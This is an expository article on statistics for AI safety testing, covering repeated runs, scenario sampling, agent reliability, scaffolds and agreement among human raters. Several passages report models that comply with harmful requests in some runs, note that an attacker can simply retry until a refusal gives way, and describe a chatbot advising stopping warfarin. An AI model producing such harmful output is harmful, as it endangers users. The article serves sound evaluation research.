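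Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Much of this variation was between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 25% to 11%. The instability was concentrated in requests where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Of the 112 requests involving copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

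For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen calculated how often a smaller number of runs would give the same label as the majority of the full set.

| Temperature | One run matches the majority | Three runs match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| All four pooled | 92.5% | 95.1% |

The majority is calculated from five runs in the first four rows and from all 20 in the last. When the temperatures are pooled, ten runs match 97.8% of the time. Larsen therefore recommends running each request at least three times for a benchmark, and at least ten times before a decision to deploy.

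The model complied fully in 5.9% of its responses. Running all 876 requests once would estimate that rate with a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points. In a single run, some requests that the model usually refuses will happen to produce a harmful answer, some that it usually answers harmfully will be refused, and these errors largely cancel. The 92.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that a test with one run per request gets the harm rate wrong by 7.5 points.

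Reaching 95% agreement also does not imply 95% confidence. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the time, so marking every request "refused" without running the model would be right for most responses. The majority label also comes from the same runs and the same judge as the labels compared with it, so agreement reaches 100% at 20 runs even if the judge has misread every answer.

A more serious problem is that a majority is the wrong standard for many safety decisions, because a user who is refused can ask again. If a model fully complies with a request in one run out of 20, the majority label is still "refused". A tester would have only a 14% chance of seeing the failure in three runs, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance. Larsen saw at least one full compliance in 454 combinations of request and model, and for half of these an attacker should expect to succeed within about two attempts.

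The other three models behaved much like Llama 3.1 8B. Using a second judge, Larsen reports the average share of runs that carry the majority label for each of the four models. This share, which is also the chance that one randomly chosen run matches the majority, ranges from 93.8% to 96.5%. All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may be more or less consistent.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a test more repeatable, but between 5% and 12% of requests still received mixed labels, probably because of tiny rounding differences in graphics chips' arithmetic. The judge also caused some of the variation. For one model, at least nine of the 81 requests with mixed labels at temperature zero had produced five identical responses, so the judge had labeled the same text differently. Testers who use temperature zero to get a stable score are measuring a different system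 if the product runs at 0.7.

### How quickly a score settles

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which each scenario is a conversation. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user for several turns, and another grades the transcript from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The researchers convert this grade to a scale of 0 to 100. They ran eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and legal matters ten times each, testing three sizes of the model Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and with its tendency to refuse removed.

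For the normal models, a scenario's score from a single run differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on average. With nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs are enough for their intended comparisons.

Most of that improvement arises because the nine runs are part of the ten-run set they are compared with. Their average differs from the ten-run average by one-ninth of the distance between the omitted run and the ten-run average, so a distance of 8.3 points becomes 0.9. The average of nine new runs would typically differ from the scenario's long-run score by nearly three points, as would the ten-run average.

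Three points per scenario is still good enough to detect a large difference, especially after averaging over several scenarios, but small differences are harder to detect. Gautam and colleagues also compared two families of models on 36 Norwegian scenarios, again with ten runs. The larger of two versions of the Norwegian model Borealis scored 1.4 points higher than the smaller one, but each version's score had a standard deviation of between four and five points across runs of the whole set. They sensibly treat the improvement as a plateau.

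### Two kinds of accuracy

An average over eight scenarios, even a perfectly stable one, measures performance on only those eight. NIST's AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the expected performance on a benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the expected performance on all similar questions.

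The same distinction applies to a harm rate. Suppose a tester runs n scenarios K times each. Let σ²_w be the average variance between runs of the same scenario, and σ²_b the variance between scenarios in their underlying failure rates. If the tester only wants the harm rate for these particular scenarios, the variance of the estimate is

σ²_w / (nK).

For the harm rate over all similar scenarios, it is

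σ²_b / n + σ²_w / (nK).

As in Miller's formula for comparing two models, more runs shrink only the terms that contain K.

For example, a chatbot might have a weakness that affects 10% of the scenarios it could encounter. If it gives a harmful response in 30% of runs on those scenarios and never on the others, its true harm rate is 3%, σ²_b is 0.0081 and σ²_w is 0.021. The table shows the standard error of the measured harm rate, in percentage points, for several tests.

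| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total responses | Error for these scenarios | Error for all similar scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.26 | 1.66 |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The three tests with 3,000 responses each are equally precise about the chatbot's behavior on their own scenarios, but their precision in estimating its behavior on other scenarios differs by a factor of five. Increasing the number of runs per scenario from ten to 100 on the same 300 scenarios requires another 27,000 responses and reduces the error from 0.58 to 0.53 points.

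The test with 30 scenarios can also badly underestimate the harm rate. There is a 4% chance that none of the 30 touches the weakness, in which case all 3,000 responses would be harmless. A tester who treated them as independent would report an upper confidence bound of 0.1% for a chatbot whose true harm rate is 30 times as high.

Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). They compared three ways of calculating the error.

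The most common method bases the confidence interval on the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. This interval is valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from sampling the questions, and a benchmark's questions are fixed. A second method treats the two kinds of accuracy separately and uses several runs per question, as in the formulas above. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could conclude that one model in such a pair was better at those particular questions, but not that it was better at that kind of question in general.

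The third method is a *generalized linear mixed model*, which is common in medicine and ecology but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, it assumes that if p is the chance that model m answers question q correctly, then

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a_m + d_q.

Here a_m is the ability of the model and d_q is the easiness of the question. In the "mixed" part, the analyst treats each d_q as a random draw, usually from a bell-shaped distribution, and estimates the distribution's width. The width measures the variation between questions, and the fitted p gives the variation between runs. The analyst calculates generalized accuracy by averaging p over the whole distribution of questions, including questions that were not asked.

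The statistical model produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than either of the other methods, with similar estimates of the accuracy itself. It is more precise because it uses the results of all 22 systems to estimate how hard each question is. It also helped to check the benchmark. Chemistry questions were unusually hard for the systems, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the systems.

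The extra precision depends on the model's assumptions, which are riskier for safety tests. In the example above, nine scenarios in ten never produce harm and the rest produce it often. A bell-shaped curve describes that population poorly, and a regulator concerned with a 1% harm rate cares mostly about its tail. The problem is milder for the three NIST benchmarks, which all measure ability. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, already uses a mixed model on repeated runs of safety benchmarks, giving each prompt its own baseline. For an acceptance decision, the wider interval from the second method is the safer choice unless the analyst has closely checked the model's fit.

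Similar modelling can also improve estimates of repeated success when there are only a few runs. If a system succeeds at a task in all five runs, the simple estimate of its chance of succeeding 60 times in a row is 100%, which is too optimistic. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) assumes that the success rates of all the tasks come from a shared distribution, and adjusts the estimate for each task using the results on the others. With ten runs per task, this cut the average error in the estimated chance of 60 straight successes from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points. That is a large gain for ranking products, but the remaining error is far too big for a decision about a 1% limit.

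### Agents that succeed, but not every time

Run-to-run variation matters more for an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser or a company's booking system. A user who gives an agent a task usually gets one attempt.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses four dimensions of reliability borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it copes with rephrased instructions, broken tools and changed data formats. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are.

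They turned these into 12 metrics. For consistency of outcomes, the agent attempts each task K times and succeeds in a proportion p̂ of them. The score is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)².

On the consistency metric, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent with a 70% success rate on every task scores only 0.16. Rabanser and colleagues used only five runs, which somewhat inflates their scores. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. A chatbot that always explains how to make a bomb would score 1, so the metric can supplement a harm rate but cannot replace it.

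The predictability measure uses the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. If c is the agent's stated confidence that it will succeed at a task, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)². An agent that is 90% confident on each of ten tasks and completes six scores 0.67.

The safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

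where severity runs from 0.25 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average on purpose. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99, and averaging that with anything else would hide the catastrophe.

The researchers described an early version of the work, covering 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They used it to argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement of testing, not an optional setting. The published version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

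Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models gave more accurate estimates of their own confidence and broke fewer rules, but their consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of attempting a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the same instruction was reworded.

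The finding has held up as newer models have been added to the study, though it rests on only two benchmarks. A regulator also could not use the safety results for certification. Even if a model passed all 26 tasks on all five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 2.3% if all 130 attempts were independent, and about 11% if every run of a task always gave the same result.

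Repeated runs can show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which a single harm rate cannot. Two agents may both fail 10% of the time, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each day. The first agent's developer can fix the failures or block those tasks, but a person needs to check everything the second agent does.

### When the test conditions change

The runs described so far differed only by chance or by temperature. Testers also make choices that stay fixed throughout a test, such as whether to offer multiple-choice answers. Adding more scenarios or runs will not average out the effect of such a choice, because it is the same in all of them.

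*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and passes on its answers. Gringras tested six leading models from early 2026 on 2,617 cases from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and refusing the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 responses.

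The models gave a safe response in 75.9% of cases when they answered directly. The rate was 75.1% with a scaffold that let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and 75.0% with one that added a critic to review the answer. It fell to 68.6% with the third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the results.

Some models' scores changed by much more than these averages, in both directions. On the flattery questions, map-reduce cut Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A regulator could not have told from a scaffold's average effect how it changed a particular model's score.

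Gringras traced much of the map-reduce effect to a flaw in the test. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. The copies of the model then answered an open question, and the last step had to convert their answers back into a letter. Gringras ran a further experiment with 220 items, each presented both as multiple-choice and as an open question. On the flattery items, the share of safe answers was 33.7% with multiple choice and 53.3% with open questions. On the bias items, it was 94.3% and 99.2%.

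The second gap is small in percentage points, but the failure rate fell from 5.7% to 0.8%. Taken at face value, these rates would put the same models well above a 3% limit in one format and well below it in the other. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge assessed the open ones. This matters little to the regulator, since the published score would include the effects of both format and scoring. The format also changed which model did best on the flattery items, from GPT-5.2 with multiple choice to Claude Opus 4.6 with open answers.

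The choice of auditor similarly affects the results of simulated conversations. Gautam and colleagues found that the system under test influenced the score most, but that the auditor and the judge also had substantial effects. A very strong auditor pushed all the normal models towards failure, until the differences between them disappeared.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists faced this problem long ago in school examinations, where a pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner. They developed *generalizability theory*, which splits the variation in scores by source and then calculates how reliable a different test design would be.

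Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied it to 22 agent benchmarks. Suppose testers try every model on t tasks through a scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting ranking of models is

M / [M + S/a + T/t + E/(a × t)].

M is the variance due to lasting differences between the models. S is the variance from some models doing better with particular scaffolds, and T is the variance from some models doing better on particular tasks. E is the remaining variance. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would be the same with new tasks and scaffolds, and a reliability of 0 means the ranking is all noise.

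Adding tasks shrinks the terms with t towards zero but doesn't change S/a. If M and S are equal and the testers use two scaffolds, the reliability can't exceed 0.67, however many tasks they add. In the public results that Hardy and colleagues analysed, most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability by less than 0.1.

Whether variation in scores counts as noise depends on what the tester wants to rank. Hardy and colleagues found a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 when ranking fixed combinations of a model and a scaffold, as a customer would buy them, but only 0.15 to 0.84 when ranking the underlying models. A regulator who has to approve one product is judging a fixed combination, and can avoid much of this noise by testing the product exactly as the developer will sell it. The approval then covers only that configuration, not others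 that use the same model.

Gringras did the same calculation for a single overall safety score and got a reliability of 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Only five models had complete data, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds instead of four of each would raise the reliability to about 0.5, by the same method. The largest source of noise was that different models did well on different benchmarks, which is a good reason to set a separate limit for each kind of harm.

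Both analyses concern rankings. A change that made every model fail twice as often might leave the ranking and its reliability unchanged but could push all the models over a regulator's limit. To decide whether to accept a model, the tester therefore has to test it under the conditions of real use, or test it under several sets of conditions and apply the limit to the worst result.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

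If new scenarios are free, the formulas above imply that a tester estimating an average harm rate should run as many scenarios as possible, once each. For example, a tester with 12,000 prompts and money for 5,000 responses should draw 5,000 prompts at random.

Usually a good scenario costs more than a run, because somebody has to write it and check it. Let c_s be the cost of a scenario and c_r the cost of running and scoring it once. For a fixed budget, the error is smallest when the number of runs per scenario is about

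K = √[(σ²_w / σ²_b) × (c_s / c_r)].

If a scenario costs $20, a scored run costs $1 and the budget is $10,000, the formula gives seven runs per scenario for the chatbot with the 3% harm rate. The tester can then afford 370 scenarios, and the standard error is 0.55 points. With one run each, the tester could afford 476 scenarios, but the error would be 0.78 points. With 50 runs each, the budget would cover 142 scenarios and the error would be 0.77 points. Anything from three to 15 runs keeps the error below 0.6 points, so the exact number isn't critical.

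Larsen's data show roughly how quickly repeated runs lose their value in a real safety test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the total variance of the verdict "refused or not" was 0.14. Differences between runs of the same request accounted for at most about 0.08, so at least 43% of the variance came from differences between requests. At that level, ten runs of one request are worth no more than about two separate requests, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three. Three runs per request is a reasonable choice if requests are expensive, but not a minimum for every benchmark.

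A tester can't know these variances in advance or estimate them from one run per scenario. A solution that needs relatively few extra runs is to run every scenario once, then run a random sample of perhaps 100 scenarios five or ten more times each. The repeated runs show whether the failures come from a few bad scenarios or from chance on many, and the tester can use the result to set K for the next test.

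Repeated runs are also more useful if they vary the test. When users will phrase a request in many ways, each run can use a different phrasing with little extra effort, so that the average covers variation in wording as well as chance. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

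Repeating each scenario becomes more important, relative to adding new ones, when a single failure can do serious damage and the user can keep trying. For a request about nerve agents, whether it ever works matters more than the average result over many scenarios. A regulator could then require one run on each of thousands of ordinary scenarios and at least 59 on each of the few dozen most dangerous. If a dangerous request works at least 5% of the time, 59 runs give at least a 95% chance of seeing it work.

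## How far human raters agree

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is right. Raters often disagree, though, and there are several ways to measure how much.

### Four measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because one verdict is much more common than the other. If two raters each called 1% of responses harmful at random, they would still agree on about 98% of responses.

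*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

For yes-or-no verdicts, p_e is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the shares of responses that the two raters flag. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. It is meant for two raters who sort responses into categories. When the categories have an order, such as low, moderate and high risk, a weighted version counts close ratings as partial agreement.

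*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters and with categorical or numerical ratings, even when some raters have skipped some responses.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) suits numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 5. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses themselves:

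ICC = V_responses / (V_responses + V_raters + V_rest).

V_raters is the variation from some raters being harsher than others, and V_rest is all the remaining variation, including raters' different reactions to particular responses. Another version of the ICC leaves out V_raters, so a rater who always marks one point lower does not reduce the ICC. That version is fine for ranking chatbots, but a regulator with a fixed pass mark needs the version that includes V_raters, because a constant one-point difference can decide whether a system passes.

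### When harm is rare

Suppose two raters each read the same 1,000 responses, with these results:

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 5 | 10 |
| First rater: harmless | 10 | 975 |

The two raters agree on 980 of 1,000 responses, or 98%. Each flags 15 responses, so chance agreement is 0.015² + 0.985², or 97.05%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9705) / (1 − 0.9705), or about 0.32. If each rater had flagged half of the responses, with the same 98% agreement, kappa would have been 0.96.

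Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), it tends to appear once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. In a safety test, harmless responses often make up more than 95%.

Testers often turn to Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa because it calculates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare outcomes. For these two raters, AC1 is 0.98 and kappa is 0.32, but AC1 adds no information beyond the percentage agreement. Kappa is more informative here because it reflects the raters' disagreement over flagged responses. When one rater flags a response, the other agrees only a third of the time, and these are the cases that matter to a regulator who wants to count harmful responses. *Measuring agreement among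 several raters classifying subjects* (2025) recommends checking agreement separately for each category, which would reveal this disagreement whichever coefficient the tester uses.

The two raters also report the same harm rate, 1.5%, which could completely hide their disagreement. Suppose the regulator requires the upper confidence bound to be below 3%. The chatbot passes if only the responses that both raters flagged are counted, since the rate is then 0.5% and the bound is just over 1%. It fails if every response that either rater flagged is counted, because the rate rises to 2.5% and the bound to about 3.5%.

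Estimates of kappa are imprecise when harm is rare. Only 25 of the 1,000 responses received any flag, and these provide nearly all the information about whether the raters recognise the same harms. A 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually interpret these coefficients using a few published scales. The best known comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Landis and Koch, who illustrated their methods with neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. They called their divisions clearly arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example. Krippendorff, who worked on the analysis of texts and media, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha above 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. He added that the standard should depend on the consequences of a wrong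 conclusion. Koo and Li wrote their 2016 ICC guideline for researchers in chiropractic medicine, and Cicchetti proposed an older, more lenient scale for psychological tests.

| Scale | Coefficient | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | Below 0.667 unreliable, 0.667–0.80 tentative, above 0.80 reliable |
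| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
| Koo and Li | ICC | Below 0.50 poor, 0.50–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

An ICC of 0.42 is "fair" on Cicchetti's scale and "poor" on Koo and Li's. Changing the coefficient can also change the label. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, two clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* (2025) notes that a level of agreement that psychologists would call good may be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work.

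None of these scales can justify a regulatory threshold, because the same raters would get different coefficients on different tests. Suppose every rater flags 80% of the truly harmful responses (a *sensitivity* of 80%) and clears 99% of the harmless ones (a *specificity* of 99%). If they make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| True harm rate | Kappa between two raters | Rate one rater reports | Rate by majority of three | Rate by majority of five |
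|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.71 | 16.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| 1% | 0.35 | 1.8% | 0.93% | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 1.1% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but their kappa falls from "substantial" to near zero as harm becomes rarer. Regulators who required a kappa of 0.6 would therefore reject tests of safe systems and accept tests of dangerous ones.

A single rater who wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will report a harm rate of about 1% even if the system is perfectly safe, so one rater per response can't show that a system is below a 0.5% limit. Taking the majority verdict of three raters removes nearly all of these false alarms. It is cheaper to have one rater read everything and two more read only what the first one flagged, but the first rater misses a fifth of harmful responses, and the other two never see them.

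### One rater or a panel

The average of several raters is more reliable than any one of them, because their individual quirks partly cancel. If R is the reliability of a single rater, the *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R].

A study can therefore publish two very different ICCs for the same data. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and self-harm. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including severity of potential harm, correctness and empathy. The single-rater ICC over all factors was 0.269. The formula predicts an ICC of 0.525 for the average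 of three raters, which matches the value the study reports.

The formula also gives the panel size needed for a chosen reliability. With a single-rater ICC of 0.269, a panel needs 11 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.80. The single-rater ICC was lowest, at 0.087, for how clearly the chatbot explained its own limits, and a panel would need 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 on that factor.

The right ICC to use depends on how the tester will produce the scores. If three psychiatrists score every response and the tester uses their average, the panel's ICC applies. If the three score only a sample to check the method and one psychiatrist scores the rest, the lower, single-rater ICC applies.

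A high panel ICC still doesn't guarantee an accurate overall score. The three psychiatrists' average marks were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. If they were a random sample of psychiatrists, the overall average would have a standard error of about 0.17 points from the choice of psychiatrists alone. Only adding psychiatrists would reduce that error. Scoring 360,000 responses instead of 360 wouldn't, because the same three people would apply the same marking habits to all of them.

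### Dividing a budget between responses and raters

A tester who can pay for 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 responses, or ten people rate each of 100. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have run a series of simulations to study which is better. Each simulation starts from data in which many people rated the same items, such as comments on social media. The researchers simulate one AI system that answers as the human raters do and another with some noise added, then check how many ratings a statistical test needs to distinguish the two.

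*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024; published in the proceedings of the EACL language-technology conference in 2026) found that even five to ten numerical ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, detecting the worse system by its average error took at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, far more than most test sets contain.

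The requirement is lower when raters use categories such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500. They compared counting how often a system matches the majority verdict on each item with a second method that uses the full spread of verdicts. The second method distinguishes an item on which raters split 51 to 49 from one on which they all agree. The table shows the fewest total ratings needed to tell the two systems apart when the noise level was 30%.

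| Data | Majority vote: total ratings | Majority vote: raters per item | Spread of opinion: total ratings | Spread of opinion: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

When the goal was to find the majority vote, money was mostly better spent on new items than on extra raters. Measuring the spread of opinion worked best with dozens of raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual three to five raters per item often leave testers with too few items for the first goal and too few raters for the second, and that testers often need more than ten raters per item.

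A small panel gives little information about the spread of opinion. If three randomly chosen clinicians all call a response harmless, up to 63% of clinicians could still call it harmful, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to 45% if five clinicians all call it harmless, and to 26% if ten do.

The large panels in the table are a serious problem for safety testing because they leave few items to test. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight items. This was enough in the simulation because the worse system was slightly worse on every item, so any eight would reveal the difference. A chatbot that is dangerous on 1% of scenarios would probably behave well on all eight.

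These simulations also treated every rating as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling from real data in which they could follow each rater from item to item. In the data on toxic comments, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed for the majority-vote comparison from 500 to 2,500 and doubled it for several other measures.

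The advice to use one rater per item for a majority vote also applies less widely than it had seemed. In the newer study, the smallest sufficient budget for the chatbot conversations was 5,000 ratings, and 40 raters per conversation gave the clearest result. All this work is about comparing two systems, and the researchers have not yet checked the recommended numbers by collecting new ratings. Regulators can conclude that the number of different raters matters as well as the number of ratings, but they shouldn't adopt 10 or 25 as a standard.

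### What happens when clinicians do the scoring

Most panels that score chatbots in health care are small. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged chatbots' answers. At least 47 used five evaluators or fewer, and 22 of those used only one or two. Only 12 studies assessed whether the answers could cause harm. The limitation researchers reported most often was the subjectivity of their own evaluators.

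Agreement within such panels ranges from poor to almost perfect, depending largely on what the clinicians have to decide. In *Assessment of Stage Two Hypertension Treatment Plans Written by Generative AI*, Metzger, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked 12 chatbots for a treatment plan for a 50-year-old man with high blood pressure. Six reviewers, ranging from medical students to cardiology faculty, scored each plan from 1 to 3. The single-rater ICC was 0.42 for following clinical guidelines, 0.56 for detail, 0.46 for safety and 0.59 for the total.

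The safety result is surprising because the scoring rule was close to a checklist. A plan earned full marks if it gave credible sources and told the user to see a health professional, two marks if it did only one of these, and one mark if it did neither. The reviewers still disagreed often, perhaps over which sources were credible. The ICCs are very imprecise because there were only 12 plans (Koo and Li recommend at least 30 samples). By the Spearman–Brown formula, though, the average of all six reviewers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.84 for safety. The panel, unlike a single reviewer, was therefore reliable enough to separate the best chatbots from the worst.

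Two oral surgeons agreed far more closely in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery* (2026), by Karaca, Başer and colleagues. They judged 120 responses from four chatbots to questions about complications after wisdom tooth removal. For each of the 30 scenarios, the researchers had listed three essential treatment steps, the right referral, one harmful recommendation and one dangerous omission. The surgeons checked each response against this list. They agreed about referral and dangerous omissions on all 120 responses, and about the level of clinical risk on 119.

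Some of these perfect scores rest on very little evidence. The kappa for harmful recommendations was 1.000, but only one response contained any. It advised stopping warfarin, a blood thinner, immediately, before consulting the doctor who had prescribed it. If one surgeon had missed it, the surgeons would still have agreed on 119 of 120 responses, but kappa would have been 0. Until the responses were re-audited, all of them had been rated free of harmful recommendations, so agreement was 100% both before and after the harmful advice was found. According to the study, agreement between the surgeons doesn't validate the criteria.

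The largest set of clinicians' judgments comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health conversations. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion, such as recommending emergency care when appropriate. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of all judgments were favourable, chance would produce agreement on about 65% of cases, so kappa is a little under 0.4. In 94% of cases only two physicians gave a judgment, so a disagreement left no majority.

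Harsh and lenient graders explained very little of this. Differences in leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. (Borgohain and Mariathas call this 2.4% an ICC and compare it with an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in another benchmark. The two are not comparable: theirs measures how much the raters' leniency varies, so a low value is good.)

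The paper attributes a further 81.8% of the variation to the individual case and treats it mainly as noise in the physicians' judgment. This overstates the noise because the statistical model has no term for the quality of the response, so a response that both physicians rightly fail adds to the 81.8% just as a disagreement does. The rate of split verdicts implies that disagreement makes up about 60% of all the variation.

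### Error or a real difference of opinion?

Researchers disagree about what figures for rater agreement mean. Some hold that each response is either harmful or not, and that disagreement comes from mistakes that better instructions, more training or a larger panel can correct. Others hold that competent people have different, defensible views about what counts as harm, and that averaging their verdicts produces a standard none of them accepts.

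The surgeons' results support the first view, since precise criteria brought almost complete agreement. HealthBench offers some support too. A separate group of physicians had labelled its conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28% where important information was missing or the wording was unclear, compared with 13% both where there was no uncertainty and where the only uncertainty was a real gap in medical knowledge. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by writing fuller scenarios, although missing or unclear information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Fuller scenarios would also make the test less realistic, because patients often leave out details that a doctor needs.

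Raters sometimes disagree with themselves, which a difference in values can't easily explain. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues make the strongest case for the second view. They interviewed their three psychiatrists and found that one looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the reply would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and the third put most weight on cultural context. The psychiatrists' scores differed in consistent ways. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for how well the chatbot explained its limits, while the first gave marks from 3 to 5. The third said in the interview that only an explicit reminder to the user had earned a high mark. If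 a mark below 3 meant failure, the failure rate would be at least 92% by the third psychiatrist's marks and close to zero by the first's.

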